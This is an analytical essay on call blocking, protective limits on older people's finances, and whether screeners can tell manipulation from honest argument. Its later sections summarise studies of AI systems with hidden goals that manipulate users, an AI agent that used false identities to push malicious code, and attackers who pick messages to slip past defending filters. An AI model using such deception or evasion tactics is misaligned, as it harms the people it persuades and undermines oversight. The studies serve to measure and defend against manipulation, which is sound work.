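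A neutral laboratory could measure how often call blocking stops wanted callers, much as Virus Bulletin tests email filters. It could recruit clinics, schools and couriers, place calls from their numbers to phones on every major network, and record which calls ring and what label each phone shows. This would at least distinguish callers most people want to hear from and callers who are merely lawful.

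### People who do not answer

Most people don't answer unknown callers even when the phone rings. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020) found that only 19% of Americans generally do. This was a serious problem for COVID-19 contact tracing that year, because health workers had to phone people who had been near an infected person and wouldn't recognize the number. Someone who missed the call might go on meeting other people for days. However, the finding doesn't mean that four in five tracing calls failed, because people were reporting what they usually do, and tracers could leave voicemails.

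Fear of scams explains only part of this reluctance to answer. In Pew's survey, Black and Hispanic adults and people with lower incomes were more likely than others to think scams are common. Yet White adults and people with higher incomes were among those less likely to answer. Women were more likely to think scams are common and less likely to answer. Perhaps people with higher incomes lose less by missing a call, whereas someone waiting to hear about a shift or a benefit payment has to take the risk.

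Telephone surveys provide a longer record. The response rate for Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Default blocking cannot have caused this, because the FCC did not permit it until 2019. Some carriers and apps were already flagging calls, which may have contributed to the last part of the fall. People who answer and then refuse to take part also lower the response rate, so it reflects how willing people are to give a stranger their time as well as how willing they are to pick up the phone.

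We can roughly compare the effects of blocking and distrust using 100 hypothetical lawful calls from unknown numbers. We assume that carriers block and label these calls at the rates in the Number Sentry study, and we treat Pew's 19% as the chance that someone answers a call that rings.

| What happens to the 100 calls | Answered |
|---|---|
| All of them ring without a label | 19 |
| Carriers block 21, and labels make no difference | 15 |
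| Carriers block 21, and nobody answers labelled calls | 11 |
| The same, but people answer every unlabelled call | 59 |

Blocking and labelling together lose the callers between four and eight answered calls. Of the 59 calls that arrive without a label, 48 go unanswered because of distrust. Real answer rates will differ from survey responses, but the difference between these losses is large enough that distrust would probably still matter more, especially as most strangers should face less blocking than debt collectors do. However, a blocked call can do more harm than an ignored one, since an ignored caller can usually leave a voicemail.

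### Whether blocking could reopen the line

One strong reply from supporters of filtering is that if people ignore strangers because so many calls are scams, letting more scams through also shuts strangers out. Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which 31% of American adults said they receive at least one scam call a day. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reports that victims of scam calls lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026, and the Detroit radio station advised against answering unknown callers at all. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (2026), the state's attorney general said residents "shouldn’t have to treat every unknown call like a threat".

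The FCC's prediction that honest callers would gain overall depends on how much more often people answer. With 21% of calls blocked, the answer rate would have to rise from 19% to about 24% to make up for the lost calls (0.19 / 0.79). If people also ignored every labelled call, the rate for the others would have to reach about 32%. These increases are modest, but they wouldn't help the callers who had lost out, such as a clinic on a blocklist whose patients now answer other callers more often.

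It is unclear whether people have become more willing to answer calls. Complaints about unwanted calls are well below their 2021 level, but trust may recover slowly, and scam calls with valid signatures damage it further. PIRG's researchers wrote in 2025 that people still don't know whether to trust caller ID and worry about missing an important call, CBS News reported. The long decline in survey responses also suggests that removing scams would not fully restore willingness to talk to strangers. Repeating Pew's 2020 question every year would be a cheap way to find out how much removing scams helps.

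### When the phone asks the questions

Questioning callers could help honest strangers whose calls go unanswered out of distrust. A patient who never answers unknown numbers may still pick up after reading that the clinic has her test result. But published measurements of how call screening affects honest callers or fraud seem to be lacking. The recent fall in unwanted calls is not good evidence that screening works, because the FCC cut nearly 1,400 phone companies off from the American network in August 2025, a month before Apple released its version of screening.

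Automated callers are already adapting to call screening. SalesAi's *AI Voice Agent Best Practices for Handling Phone Screening* advises businesses to train their AI callers to recognise a screening question, briefly give a name and reason for calling, and hold the sales pitch until a person answers. It also suggests asking customers to save the business's number in advance, since saved contacts often bypass screening. A company returning a customer's enquiry has good reason to do both, but fraudsters can automate their answers to screening questions in the same way.

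The earlier example, with $900 lost to a scam and $100 to a blocked honest call, shows what needs measuring. At a 10% chance of a scam, delivering and blocking each cost $90 on average. Let s be the share of scammers that questioning turns away, and h the share of honest callers who give up. If the delay itself costs nothing, the expected cost of asking is

0.10 × (1 − s) × $900 + 0.90 × h × $100 = $90 × (1 − s + h).

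This is below $90 only if s is greater than h, so for a call on the borderline between delivery and blocking, questioning is worthwhile only if it turns away a larger share of scammers than of honest callers. Simple recorded messages cannot answer a question, so s was probably high when phones began asking. It will fall as automated callers improve, although h may also fall as people get used to the questions.

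Phone makers could estimate h by recruiting volunteers and checking how many of the callers who hung up were people the volunteers wanted to hear from. Estimating s would be harder, because a fraudster who gives a good answer looks like any other caller until the victim discovers the fraud.

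## Whether protecting older people isolates or overrides them

A phone that questions unknown callers still lets its owner decide whether to answer. When the owner is 85 and has already lost money to a fraudster, other people often want to decide instead. Critics object that such protection cuts older people off from company and overrides their decisions. British authorities have given call blockers to thousands of older and vulnerable people since 2013, which provides some evidence on whether protection isolates them. The evidence on whether it overrides their decisions comes mostly from the rules that banks, police and courts follow when they stop people spending their own money.

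### Call blockers in British homes

The usual device, trueCall, sits between the phone socket and a landline phone. It lets trusted callers through, blocks known nuisance callers and makes everyone else identify themselves. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *trueCall* lists 120 trading standards teams and 33 police forces that have handed out the device. The same source describes a stricter setting for people with dementia as offering "100% protection".

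The first large project ran from May 2017 to April 2018. National Trading Standards' *Successful project blocks over 100,000 nuisance calls* reports that more than 1,500 devices blocked 108,918 calls, over 99% of the unwanted ones. In a survey of users, 75% said they no longer felt at risk of falling for a telephone scam. The share worried by unwanted calls fell from 79% to 17%, and the share who felt threatened or scared fell from 60% to 10%.

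These devices blocked every number the owner had not already approved, so the 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds. This approach stops nearly all fraudsters, but it also blocks legitimate callers such as a courier or a new doctor.

A second project supplied 1,084 call-blocking units, which received 283,700 calls. National Trading Standards' *Call Blocking 2019* (2021) classes 184,506 of these as calls from "invited" callers and the other 99,194 as scam or nuisance calls. An invited caller is someone the user knows, expects to hear from or has put on the trusted list. The report has no category for a stranger whose call the user would have welcomed. If a hospital rang unexpectedly from an unfamiliar number, the project would probably have recorded a nuisance call, and counted it as a success if the device blocked it.

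The Scottish Government's *Effectiveness of actions to reduce harm from nuisance calls in Scotland* made the rough judgement that devices requiring callers to do something to get through, such as say their name, seem more likely to block a wanted call than to let through an unwanted one. It still considered the devices clearly worthwhile for people at high risk.

The same research comes closest to counting ordinary calls. In the first half of 2017, trueCall units set up for vulnerable people in Scotland received 46 non-nuisance calls every four weeks, compared with 33 for other users' units. In the rest of the UK, the figures were 42 and 33. People with strict settings were therefore not short of ordinary calls compared with other users. But the Scottish Government compared two groups of users, not the same people before and after they got a blocker, so these figures can't show whether anyone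 lost contact.

### The wellbeing study

Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke (2020), in *Exploring the Impact of Call Blockers on User Well-Being*, studied people in the second project. When they applied, 770 of them filled in an online questionnaire, rating seven statements, such as "I've been feeling useful", from 1 to 5 by how often each had been true in the past two weeks. Three months after installation, project staff phoned and asked the same questions. Only 181 people, or 24%, answered both times, partly because the pandemic cut the study short.

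Their average score rose from 21 to 26 out of 35, from well below the national average of 25.2 to slightly above it. There was no control group, and some of the rise probably had other causes. People tend to apply for a blocker after a bad run of calls, and bad runs often end by themselves. Participants gave their first answers on a web form and their second to the team that had supplied a free device, which may have made the second answers more positive. Those who stayed in the study were also less likely to have had low wellbeing when they applied (39%, compared with 48% of all 770). Rosenorn-Lanng and Corbin-Clarke accept that they cannot infer cause and effect.

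The average rating for "I've been feeling close to other people", the one statement of the seven that bears on isolation, rose from 3.43 to 4.02. Ratings for all seven rose by similar amounts, so this may reflect a generally better mood on the phone, but it is hard to reconcile with blockers having left most users feeling cut off. In the wider project, 84% of the 529 people surveyed after three months felt more confident about answering the phone, so some may have started answering more calls from friends.

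Neither project seems to have counted the wanted calls people missed, or compared how often people spoke to others before and after. A better trial was feasible because people applied for all 2,014 available units within eight days. The team could have chosen at random who got one first and compared them with those still waiting. It could also have rung back a sample of blocked numbers to find out who had called. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, commissioned a randomised trial of the national do-not-call register in 2014 and found that registering cut nuisance calls by about a third.

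### How many scams the blockers prevent

trueCall's maker estimates the number of scams prevented by multiplying four figures. For a scheme whose users receive 229,700 nuisance calls, it assumes that 21% are scams, that the device blocks 91% of those, and that 0.59% of the blocked scam calls would have succeeded:

229,700 × 0.21 × 0.91 × 0.0059 ≈ 259 scams prevented.

The 91% is the lowest result from the maker's own checks against outside lists of scam numbers. The 0.59% matters more but has less evidence to support it. South Ayrshire Trading Standards (2023) used the same rate to predict that its blockers would prevent 329 scams by stopping 55,815 scam calls. The Scottish Government assumed that 4.5% of scam calls succeed against the 2% of people who receive the most nuisance calls, and 0.4% against everyone else, but warned that many of its numbers have little empirical basis.

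| Share of scam calls that would succeed | Scams prevented |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the earlier example of one in a thousand) | 44 |
| 0.4% (Scottish Government, most people) | 176 |
| 0.59% (the maker) | 259 |
| 4.5% (Scottish Government, worst-affected 2%) | 1,975 |

The second British project allows a rough check of the 0.59% figure. Its users received about 23 nuisance calls a month. On the maker's assumptions, 100 such people without blockers would fall for about 17 scams in six months (100 × 138 × 0.21 × 0.0059). Before installation, 228 applicants said they had lost money, or 21 for every 100 devices installed. In the wellbeing study, it was only about 8 per 100. The 0.59% is therefore believable for people troubled enough to apply, but probably too high for an ordinary household.

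None of the 529 people surveyed after three months reported a further loss. At the earlier rates, between about 22 and 55 of them would have. Some may have been too embarrassed to report a loss or may not have noticed one, but a fall to zero is good evidence that the blockers prevented fraud.

The financial estimate is weaker. National Trading Standards put the savings at £20.2 million, or £32 for every £1 spent, by extrapolating from 76 people who said how much they had lost. One of them had lost £100,000. Without that person, the average loss falls from £7,198 to £5,960, and the estimated savings fall by 17%. The calculation also assumes that people would have kept losing money at the same rate for more than four years.

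South Ayrshire's figures show why it matters that nobody counted the wanted calls that were blocked. The council expected its blockers to save households £972,116 by stopping 203,168 nuisance calls, or about £4.80 per call. If one blocked call in 20 was wanted, and missing it cost the user £96, the losses would cancel the savings. If only one in 100 was wanted, the loss from each would have to be about £480 to cancel them. These sums leave out the relief of a quiet phone, which users clearly valued. One cancer patient wrote that it was restful to know that only friends and acquaintances would get in touch.

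### Loneliness and fraud

A 92-year-old whom National Trading Standards calls Mr A lived alone in sheltered housing and had fallen for scams before. He said callers befriended him, and all of a sudden he was getting his card out. After a trading standards officer applied for a call blocker on his behalf, the housing manager thought he seemed much brighter. But the callers who took his money had also been company. If loneliness makes people easier to defraud, a blocker that leaves someone lonelier could offset some of the protection it provides.

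*The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 823 Americans aged 60 and over from whose addresses postal inspectors had intercepted payments to fraudsters. Each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more fraud incidents in the past year. The survey had no comparison group of people who had never responded to a scam, and it measured loneliness and fraud at the same time, so it can't show which came first. The review *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* describes victims who withdrew in shame, which suggests that fraud can cause isolation.

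In *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2022) questioned 26 people 13 times over six months after an initial assessment. When someone became lonelier or less satisfied with their relationships than usual, their vulnerability score tended to be higher two weeks later. The reverse pattern, in which higher vulnerability came first, was not statistically significant. The sample was very small, and a higher vulnerability score does not show that someone was defrauded.

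More company does not reliably protect people either. DeLiema and colleagues found no fewer frauds among those who lived with others, often spoke to friends and family, or asked people they trusted about money. Sur (2021), in *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization*, used repeated surveys of older people to simulate changes in their social lives. In the simulations, keeping loneliness low made people slightly less susceptible to scams, but steady social support made them more likely to report having been defrauded. Perhaps people with more support find it easier to admit what happened, or hear about bad investments from their friends.

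The quality of relationships may matter more than their number. *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Connectedness in Middle-Aged and Older Adults* (Noriega-Makarskyy, 2025) found that, among 118 adults, a strong sense of belonging was associated with lower vulnerability to financial exploitation, while the number of social roles made no clear difference. If a device turns strangers away, a woman whose children ring every evening may lose little, but a man who mostly talks to whoever happens to call could lose a good deal.

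Suppose loneliness causes the extra fraud that DeLiema and colleagues found. A blocker that made its owner half a point lonelier would then raise their risk from every kind of fraud by about 21% (1.46^0.5 ≈ 1.21), while removing 91% of the risk from phone scams. The owner's total risk would still fall if phone scams had made up more than about 19% of it. The blocker is almost certainly worth it for someone like Mr A, but it might not be for someone whom fraudsters reach mostly by post or online.

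The same survey gives a reason to prefer screeners that help people end calls. When the researchers tested each habit separately, failing to hang up on telemarketers was clearly linked to more fraud, but answering calls from unknown numbers was not.

### From a warning to a court order

A measure that doesn't limit someone's social life can still override their decisions about money. The main options differ in who decides, how much evidence is needed, and how soon the person gets control back.

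| Measure | Who decides | Evidence needed | How long it lasts | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or training | The person | None | No restriction | Ignore it |
| Trusted contact (US brokers) | The customer names one; the firm decides when to call | A concern such as possible exploitation | Until the customer changes it | Remove the contact |
| Payment delay (UK banks) | The bank | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else | Up to four business days | Complain to the bank, then the ombudsman |
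| Temporary hold (US brokers) | The firm | Reasonable belief in exploitation | 15 business days, extendable to 55 | Ask a regulator or court to end it |
| Restriction order (Singapore) | The police | Reason to believe the person will pay a scammer | 30 days, renewable up to five times | Appeal to the police commissioner |
| Guardianship (US) | A court | Usually clear and convincing evidence of incapacity | Often indefinitely | Appeal, or ask the court to restore rights |

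Warnings are the easiest measure to justify and to spread. By early 2021, nearly 700,000 people had signed up to Friends Against Scams, a British training scheme, according to National Trading Standards' *Scam and nuisance phone calls return to pre-COVID-19 levels*. Sign-ups show interest but don't measure whether the training protects people. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment in which a researcher phoned past fraud victims with a mock scam two or four weeks after they had been warned. Warned people were less likely to accept the offer outright, but a warning about that particular scam had lost some of its effect by four weeks.

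A trusted contact is an adult whom a brokerage firm can call about a customer, but who has no power over the customer's account. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, requires firms to make a reasonable effort to get a contact's name (Rule 4512), though customers may refuse to give one. The firm can tell the contact about suspected exploitation or ask about the customer's health. This works only if customers listen to their contacts, and the survey of mail-fraud victims gives little reason to assume that they will.

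FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a firm hold a suspicious withdrawal or trade. It covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must tell the customer and the customer's trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects that the contact is the exploiter. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious transfer by a customer of any age while they contact the customer or the police, though for less time than Rule 2165 allows. They must explain the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

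Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 deals with victims who have heard the warnings and don't believe them. The government reported that victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of scams reported in the first nine months of 2024, so better security against hackers would not have helped in those cases. Under the act, which took effect in July 2025, police can order banks to stop a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and use of credit. The government described the orders as a last resort, and the person can still ask the police for access to money to live on. If a warning is enough to make a choice voluntary, this is hard paternalism. The right of appeal is also weak, because appeals go to the head of the same police force.

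Guardianship is the most drastic measure, since a court can give someone else control over a person's money, medical care and where they live. The National Center for State Courts has estimated that about 1.3 million American adults live under guardianship or a similar arrangement. Counts of milder interventions are harder to find, so it is difficult to know how often a bank's hold prevents a worse restriction later.

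Evidence about a particular payment is a better basis for any of these restrictions than evidence about the sort of person making it. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a six-question measure of financial vulnerability could predict fraud up to five years later. Of 304 people, 96 scored in the most vulnerable group, and 12 of those later reported fraud. Restricting everyone in that group would have constrained 84 people who reported no fraud and missed seven of the 19 people who did. The questionnaire may be good for deciding who gets extra advice, but it is far too inaccurate to justify taking away control.

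### When the protector does the isolating

A call blocker set up by a relative can have fewer safeguards than a Singapore police order. The relative needs no evidence, the setting has no end date, and the user has nobody to appeal to. In the second British project, 39% of applications came from someone other than the user, such as a relative or a council. In its *Call blocker privacy policy*, National Trading Standards asks those applicants to get the user's consent. But a person with advanced dementia may be unable to give it, and a dishonest relative could falsely claim to have it.

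Most relatives who apply for a call-screening device mean well. *Scam calls blocker stops hundreds of thousands of nuisance calls* (Youle, 2025) describes an 85-year-old Carmarthenshire woman with Alzheimer's whom nuisance callers often left in tears until she got one. But the same device would suit a nephew who wanted to be the only person she spoke to. He could leave her old friends off the trusted list, tell her that they had stopped calling, and then suggest changes to her will.

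Courts have long dealt with cases of this kind through the law of undue influence, which lets them set aside a gift or contract that one person obtained by misusing another's trust. In English law, if someone relied on another person and then made a transaction that calls for explanation, the court can presume undue influence unless the other side shows that the decision was made freely. Independent advice helps show this, and a screener that kept the adviser out would count against whoever set it up.

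California's definition applies even more directly to filtering. Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's authority and tactics, and the unfairness of the result. The listed tactics include controlling the victim's contact with others and access to information. A son who manages his mother's calls has some of that control whether or not he abuses it, so an open record of what he blocks would protect them both. But legal action usually comes late, often after the money is gone or the victim has died.

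Some American states have tried to prevent isolation earlier by limiting what guardians can do. Catherine Falk campaigned for visiting rights after, by her account, her stepmother kept her from seeing her father, the actor Peter Falk. In 2016, New York passed a law named after him. A model law for the states, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017), generally forbids guardians to restrict visits, calls, mail or electronic messages without a specific court order. But a guardian with good cause to fear serious harm from a particular person may block that person for up to seven business days if they are family or already know the adult, and for up to 60 days otherwise.

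That rule treats strangers less generously than friends, which seems reasonable, but it still requires a reason for blocking each one and an end date for the block. Screener makers could copy it. If someone other than the phone's owner tightened the settings, the change could expire after 60 days unless the owner or an independent person renewed it. Repeated renewals would be a nuisance for honest families caring for someone with dementia, whose condition will not improve, so they would need a way to get longer approval.

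### Delaying the payment instead of the message

Blocking a call prevents a conversation that might have been harmless, while delaying a payment lets the person keep talking to anyone they like. A bank also usually has more information than a call screener. It can see the payment amount, whether the customer has paid this account before, and whether other victims have reported the account.

South Ayrshire's estimates imply that preventing a scam saves about £2,950 on average. If 0.59% of scam calls succeed, each one let through costs about £17 on average. If a wanted call from a stranger is worth £100, a screener should therefore block a call only when the chance of a scam exceeds 100 / 117, or about 85%. Suppose a scam call gets through and the victim tries to send the £2,950. Delaying the payment costs an honest customer perhaps £20 in inconvenience and prevents half of the frauds it interrupts,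 so it is worthwhile when the chance of fraud exceeds 20 / (20 + 1,475), or about 1.3%.

The inconvenience and success figures are invented, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if they changed a lot. That doesn't mean that banks should delay every payment with more than a 1.3% chance of being fraudulent. At that threshold, a bank would delay about 74 honest payments for each fraudulent one, and customers who kept having to explain themselves might move their money elsewhere. A delay can also cost far more than £20 if the payment is for a house.

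Payment delays have gaps that call blocking does not. They don't reduce the distress of constant calls, which was a main reason people wanted a blocker. A fraudster can also get round a delay by asking for cash or gift cards. The British rule covers bank transfers, so it would not have helped Mr A, who was reading out his card number. To protect him, his bank would have had to limit phone payments on the card, ideally with his agreement and at an amount he chose.

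## Whether an AI can tell manipulation from honest argument

A manipulative argument may contain no false statement, whereas a scam nearly always contains a lie that somebody can check, such as a claim that the caller works for the bank or that a parcel is waiting. Suppose a man wants a woman he has never met to leave her money to an animal charity. Over several months he sends her true stories about neglected dogs and true figures on waste at the hospital fund she used to support, but nothing about the good the fund does. An honest supporter of the charity might send her some of the same stories. The two senders differ in why they chose them, and the text doesn't show their reasons.

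Some manipulation involves lies. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. Checking the accounts and the code is enough to expose such an attempt, but the man with the dog stories leaves nothing similar to check.

A screener also has to decide which kinds of influence its owner would object to. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong. A doctor who shows a smoker pictures of diseased lungs to frighten them is appealing to fear, but many smokers would later be grateful. Detecting that appeal isn't enough to determine whether the software should warn the smoker about it.

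### Christiano's argument from equal skill

In their 2021 exchange, Dai pressed Christiano on the case where nothing can be checked. He imagined telling his own AI assistant to talk with Christiano on his behalf, for a very long time if necessary, until Christiano adopted some moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. The assistant would try not to trigger Christiano's filters. Dai asked how the filters could distinguish this from a normal conversation about ethics, and what sentence they might show Christiano to help him decide.

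Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. An attacker who picks a message for its effect must first predict that effect. A defender of equal skill can make the same prediction and warn the reader if the message would lead them into what they would consider a mistake. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than guess whether its sender was malicious. He admitted that the attacker has an advantage, since the defender must guard against every message and the attacker needs only one to succeed. He thought his proposed deposits and legal liability would partly make up for this.

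He also gave a more formal version. The reader's AI acts on its best estimate of J, the judgement the reader would reach after ideal reflection. It cannot observe J, only the opinion the reader actually arrives at. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot push that estimate in a direction the attacker can predict, because the AI can foresee the same push and allow for it. When a message predictably changes the reader's mind, the AI gives the new opinion less weight, much as a friend gives less weight to a promise someone makes after drinking.

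This version protects what the AI does on the reader's behalf, but the message may still change the reader's mind unless the AI also warns them or withholds it. Christiano listed other complications: nobody has a definition of ideal reflection, an AI that defers to its owner does more than treat the owner's opinions as evidence, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not.

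### Ten drafts and one reply

Christiano suggested picturing an attacker who drafts several replies that a person might naturally send, then sends the one that pushes the reader hardest towards a conclusion X. Suppose, for illustration, that the push from a natural reply is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that honest replies are as likely to push away from X as towards it. The strongest of ten drafts then pushes towards X by about 1.54 on average.

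A single reply of that strength proves nothing, since about 6% of honest replies push at least as hard. Over 20 replies the totals separate:

- honest replies: 20 × 0 = 0, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5
- the strongest of ten drafts each time: 20 × 1.54 ≈ 31

A total of 31 is almost seven standard deviations above the honest average, so chance is not a believable explanation. The defender can see the pattern even though every message looks natural.

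A patient attacker can push the reader further before anyone notices. If he writes only two drafts each time and sends the stronger, the average push falls to about 0.56. Suppose the defender raises the alarm when the total reaches three standard deviations. The attacker with ten drafts typically gets there after about four replies, having pushed the reader by 6. The attacker with two drafts takes about 28 replies, by which time he has pushed the reader by 16. This is worrying because investment fraudsters already spend a long time on their victims.

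### The drafts nobody else sees

These calculations assume that honest replies favour neither side. If the evidence supports X, honest replies will lean towards X too. Suppose they push towards X by 1 on average. Twenty of them add up to about 20, which is 4.5 standard deviations above zero. A defender that expects a total of zero will then accuse an honest person of manipulation, and it will be more confident in that false accusation when the honest case is stronger.

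If honest replies average 1.54, their total is about 31, the same as the attacker's. The defender could tell the honest replies from the attacker's only by knowing the natural average, and only the attacker saw the nine drafts he threw away for each reply. Replies picked from ten drafts vary less than unpicked ones (their standard deviation is about 0.59), but the defender can use this only by knowing how much honest replies usually vary.

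Christiano conceded that a defender might be able to tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a given conclusion, but not whether the push is suspicious or simply the result of good reasoning. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the reader and their AI do not, or when the reader wants the AI to defer to a discussion that includes other people. Otherwise the AI could work out for itself what an honest person would say.

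That exception covers many of the messages worth receiving. People benefit from hearing from strangers largely because strangers know things they don't, such as that a job is open or that one of their beliefs is wrong. If an AI could already predict the honest version of every such message, it would have little need to let any through.

Dai described an even harder case, in which a philosophical conversation leads to a false conclusion through an error that neither the reader nor the AI can detect. Nobody has a dependable way to tell which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth. Christiano suggested putting off such questions until the period of rapid technological change was over. In the meantime, people could tell their AI not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would instead keep arguing online and tell their AI not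 to protect them.

### Saying what the filter expects

Dai tried to design a filter, suggesting that Christiano's AI could model what Dai would naturally say if nobody had manipulated him, and flag anything that didn't fit. Christiano said he had a different approach in mind, but later agreed that in Dai's hardest case his own proposal would look much like Dai's.

Dai saw a serious danger in his design. People sometimes change their minds in unexpected directions for good reasons. If Dai did this and wanted to tell Christiano, his own AI might warn him that the message would make Christiano's AI suspicious and more likely to block him, then ask whether he still wanted to send it. Many people would presumably decide not to. A society's beliefs would then depend more on its filters' predictions than on its members' thinking. Errors in the filters would also be hard to fix, because someone proposing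 a better filter would look just like an attacker trying to weaken the existing one.

Businesses already get advice on how their automated callers should answer a phone's screening questions, which is a mild version of this. Dai's version requires nearly everyone to use filters that penalise senders for surprising messages. A filter that only labelled messages, without scoring senders, would put less pressure on people to conform.

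### Language models as scam detectors

Detecting scams is easier than telling manipulation from honest argument, and recent tests show how often language models mistake honest messages for scams. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports results for several models on 1,426 messages that were not scams. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) tests ChatGPT-4 on a mixture of invented scams and legitimate messages, with and without access to a set of labelled scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) covers a larger test on scam texts collected from Reddit.

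| Detector | Honest messages flagged as scams | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two best-scoring models | 4 of 1,426 each (0.3%) | *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* |
| A commercial model | 38 of 1,426 (2.7%) | *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* |
| Gemini | 351 of 1,426 (24.6%) | *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* |
| ChatGPT-4 with labelled scams | 3.5% | *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* |
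| ChatGPT-4 alone | 17.2% | *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* |
| A Mistral model tuned to detect fraud | 60.2% | *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* |

The test messages differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Most of these rates are far worse than a good email filter's. Suppose a person receives 1,000 messages from strangers and 100 are scams. Given labelled scams, ChatGPT-4 would catch 94 and flag about 32 honest messages, so one warning in four would be wrong. Without the labelled scams, it would catch 93 and flag about 155 honest messages.

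The labelled scams reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold cannot do. However, specialised training does not guarantee better results, as the Mistral model shows. Safety features can also prevent messages from being assessed. When researchers sent the Reddit scams to GPT-5 through Microsoft's service, it rejected 6,149 of the 175,430 messages for profanity and other inappropriate content.

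Scams are harder to detect when they resemble ordinary conversation. *Scam Shield* (2025) describes a system in which several models vote. The system consistently recognised scams that mentioned payments or suspicious offers, but it missed some romance scams, which depend more on emotion than on talk of money.

### Counting manipulative cues

A screener might instead look for manipulative tactics, such as guilt or false urgency. The largest test of whether such cues matter is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Others talked to a version that had a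 hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first version contained at least one of eight cues, compared with 8.8% from the second. Yet on many measures, the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or actions, so a filter that removed every cue might have left much of the influence in place. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

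Akbulut and colleagues used another language model as a judge to count the cues. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time. The human raters may be partly responsible for the lower figure. In a small check, experts agreed slightly with the AI judge (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but no more than chance with the lay raters (−0.046). If people cannot agree on which borderline replies are manipulative, there is no agreed standard for training a screener.

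Attackers can also choose the style that is hardest to detect. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-written persuasion in six languages. Openly persuasive AI text could be easier for software to detect than human text, but subtle AI text was consistently harder.

Researchers who run the manipulative model themselves can read its private reasoning, while a recipient's screener has only the incoming messages. *CogManip* (2026) sets out rules for spotting 15 manipulation strategies, and several of them compare a model's private reasoning with what it tells the user. Under one rule, for example, the model is fabricating if it states a specific figure for which its private reasoning contains no solid evidence.

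The same lack of information can also hurt an honest sender. A judge who cannot check the facts may mistake a person who cites a lot of evidence for one who is inventing it.

### Warning the reader instead of blocking

A screener that makes this many mistakes does less harm if it only advises. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads a conversation and privately warns the user but cannot block anything. Each of 120 people made four decisions after talking to an AI adviser: whom to hire, which fund to buy, which strategy to present to a board, and which files to let a coding assistant use. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee.

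Advisers with hidden goals got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, and weak wardens also gave substantial protection in simulated conversations between AI systems. This is encouraging for Christiano, who assumed a defender of equal skill. But the adviser was instructed to pursue its goal and stay in character, not to evade a monitor, and the decisions had better and worse answers that the warden could reason about.

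Honest advisers also lost influence. The share of people who made the appropriate decision with an honest adviser was 8.6 percentage points lower when the warden was present. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an adviser's interest in the best expected return as a sign of manipulation.

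These figures give a rough estimate of when such warnings are worthwhile. If a successful manipulation and a spoiled honest conversation do equal harm, the warden helps overall only when more than about 20% of advisers are dishonest (8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0)). If the manipulation costs $900 and the spoiled conversation costs $100, the break-even share falls to about 2.7%. Warnings therefore suit high-stakes conversations with strangers better than everyday ones. The estimate probably overstates the harm warnings do to honest conversations, because people who turned down an honest coding assistant's request for folder access usually offered it specific files instead.

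In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with a different design. In their study, 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. About half saw labels under its replies identifying the kind of pressure it was using, and could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive. Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the labels and by 3.3 points with them, a 78% smaller rise.

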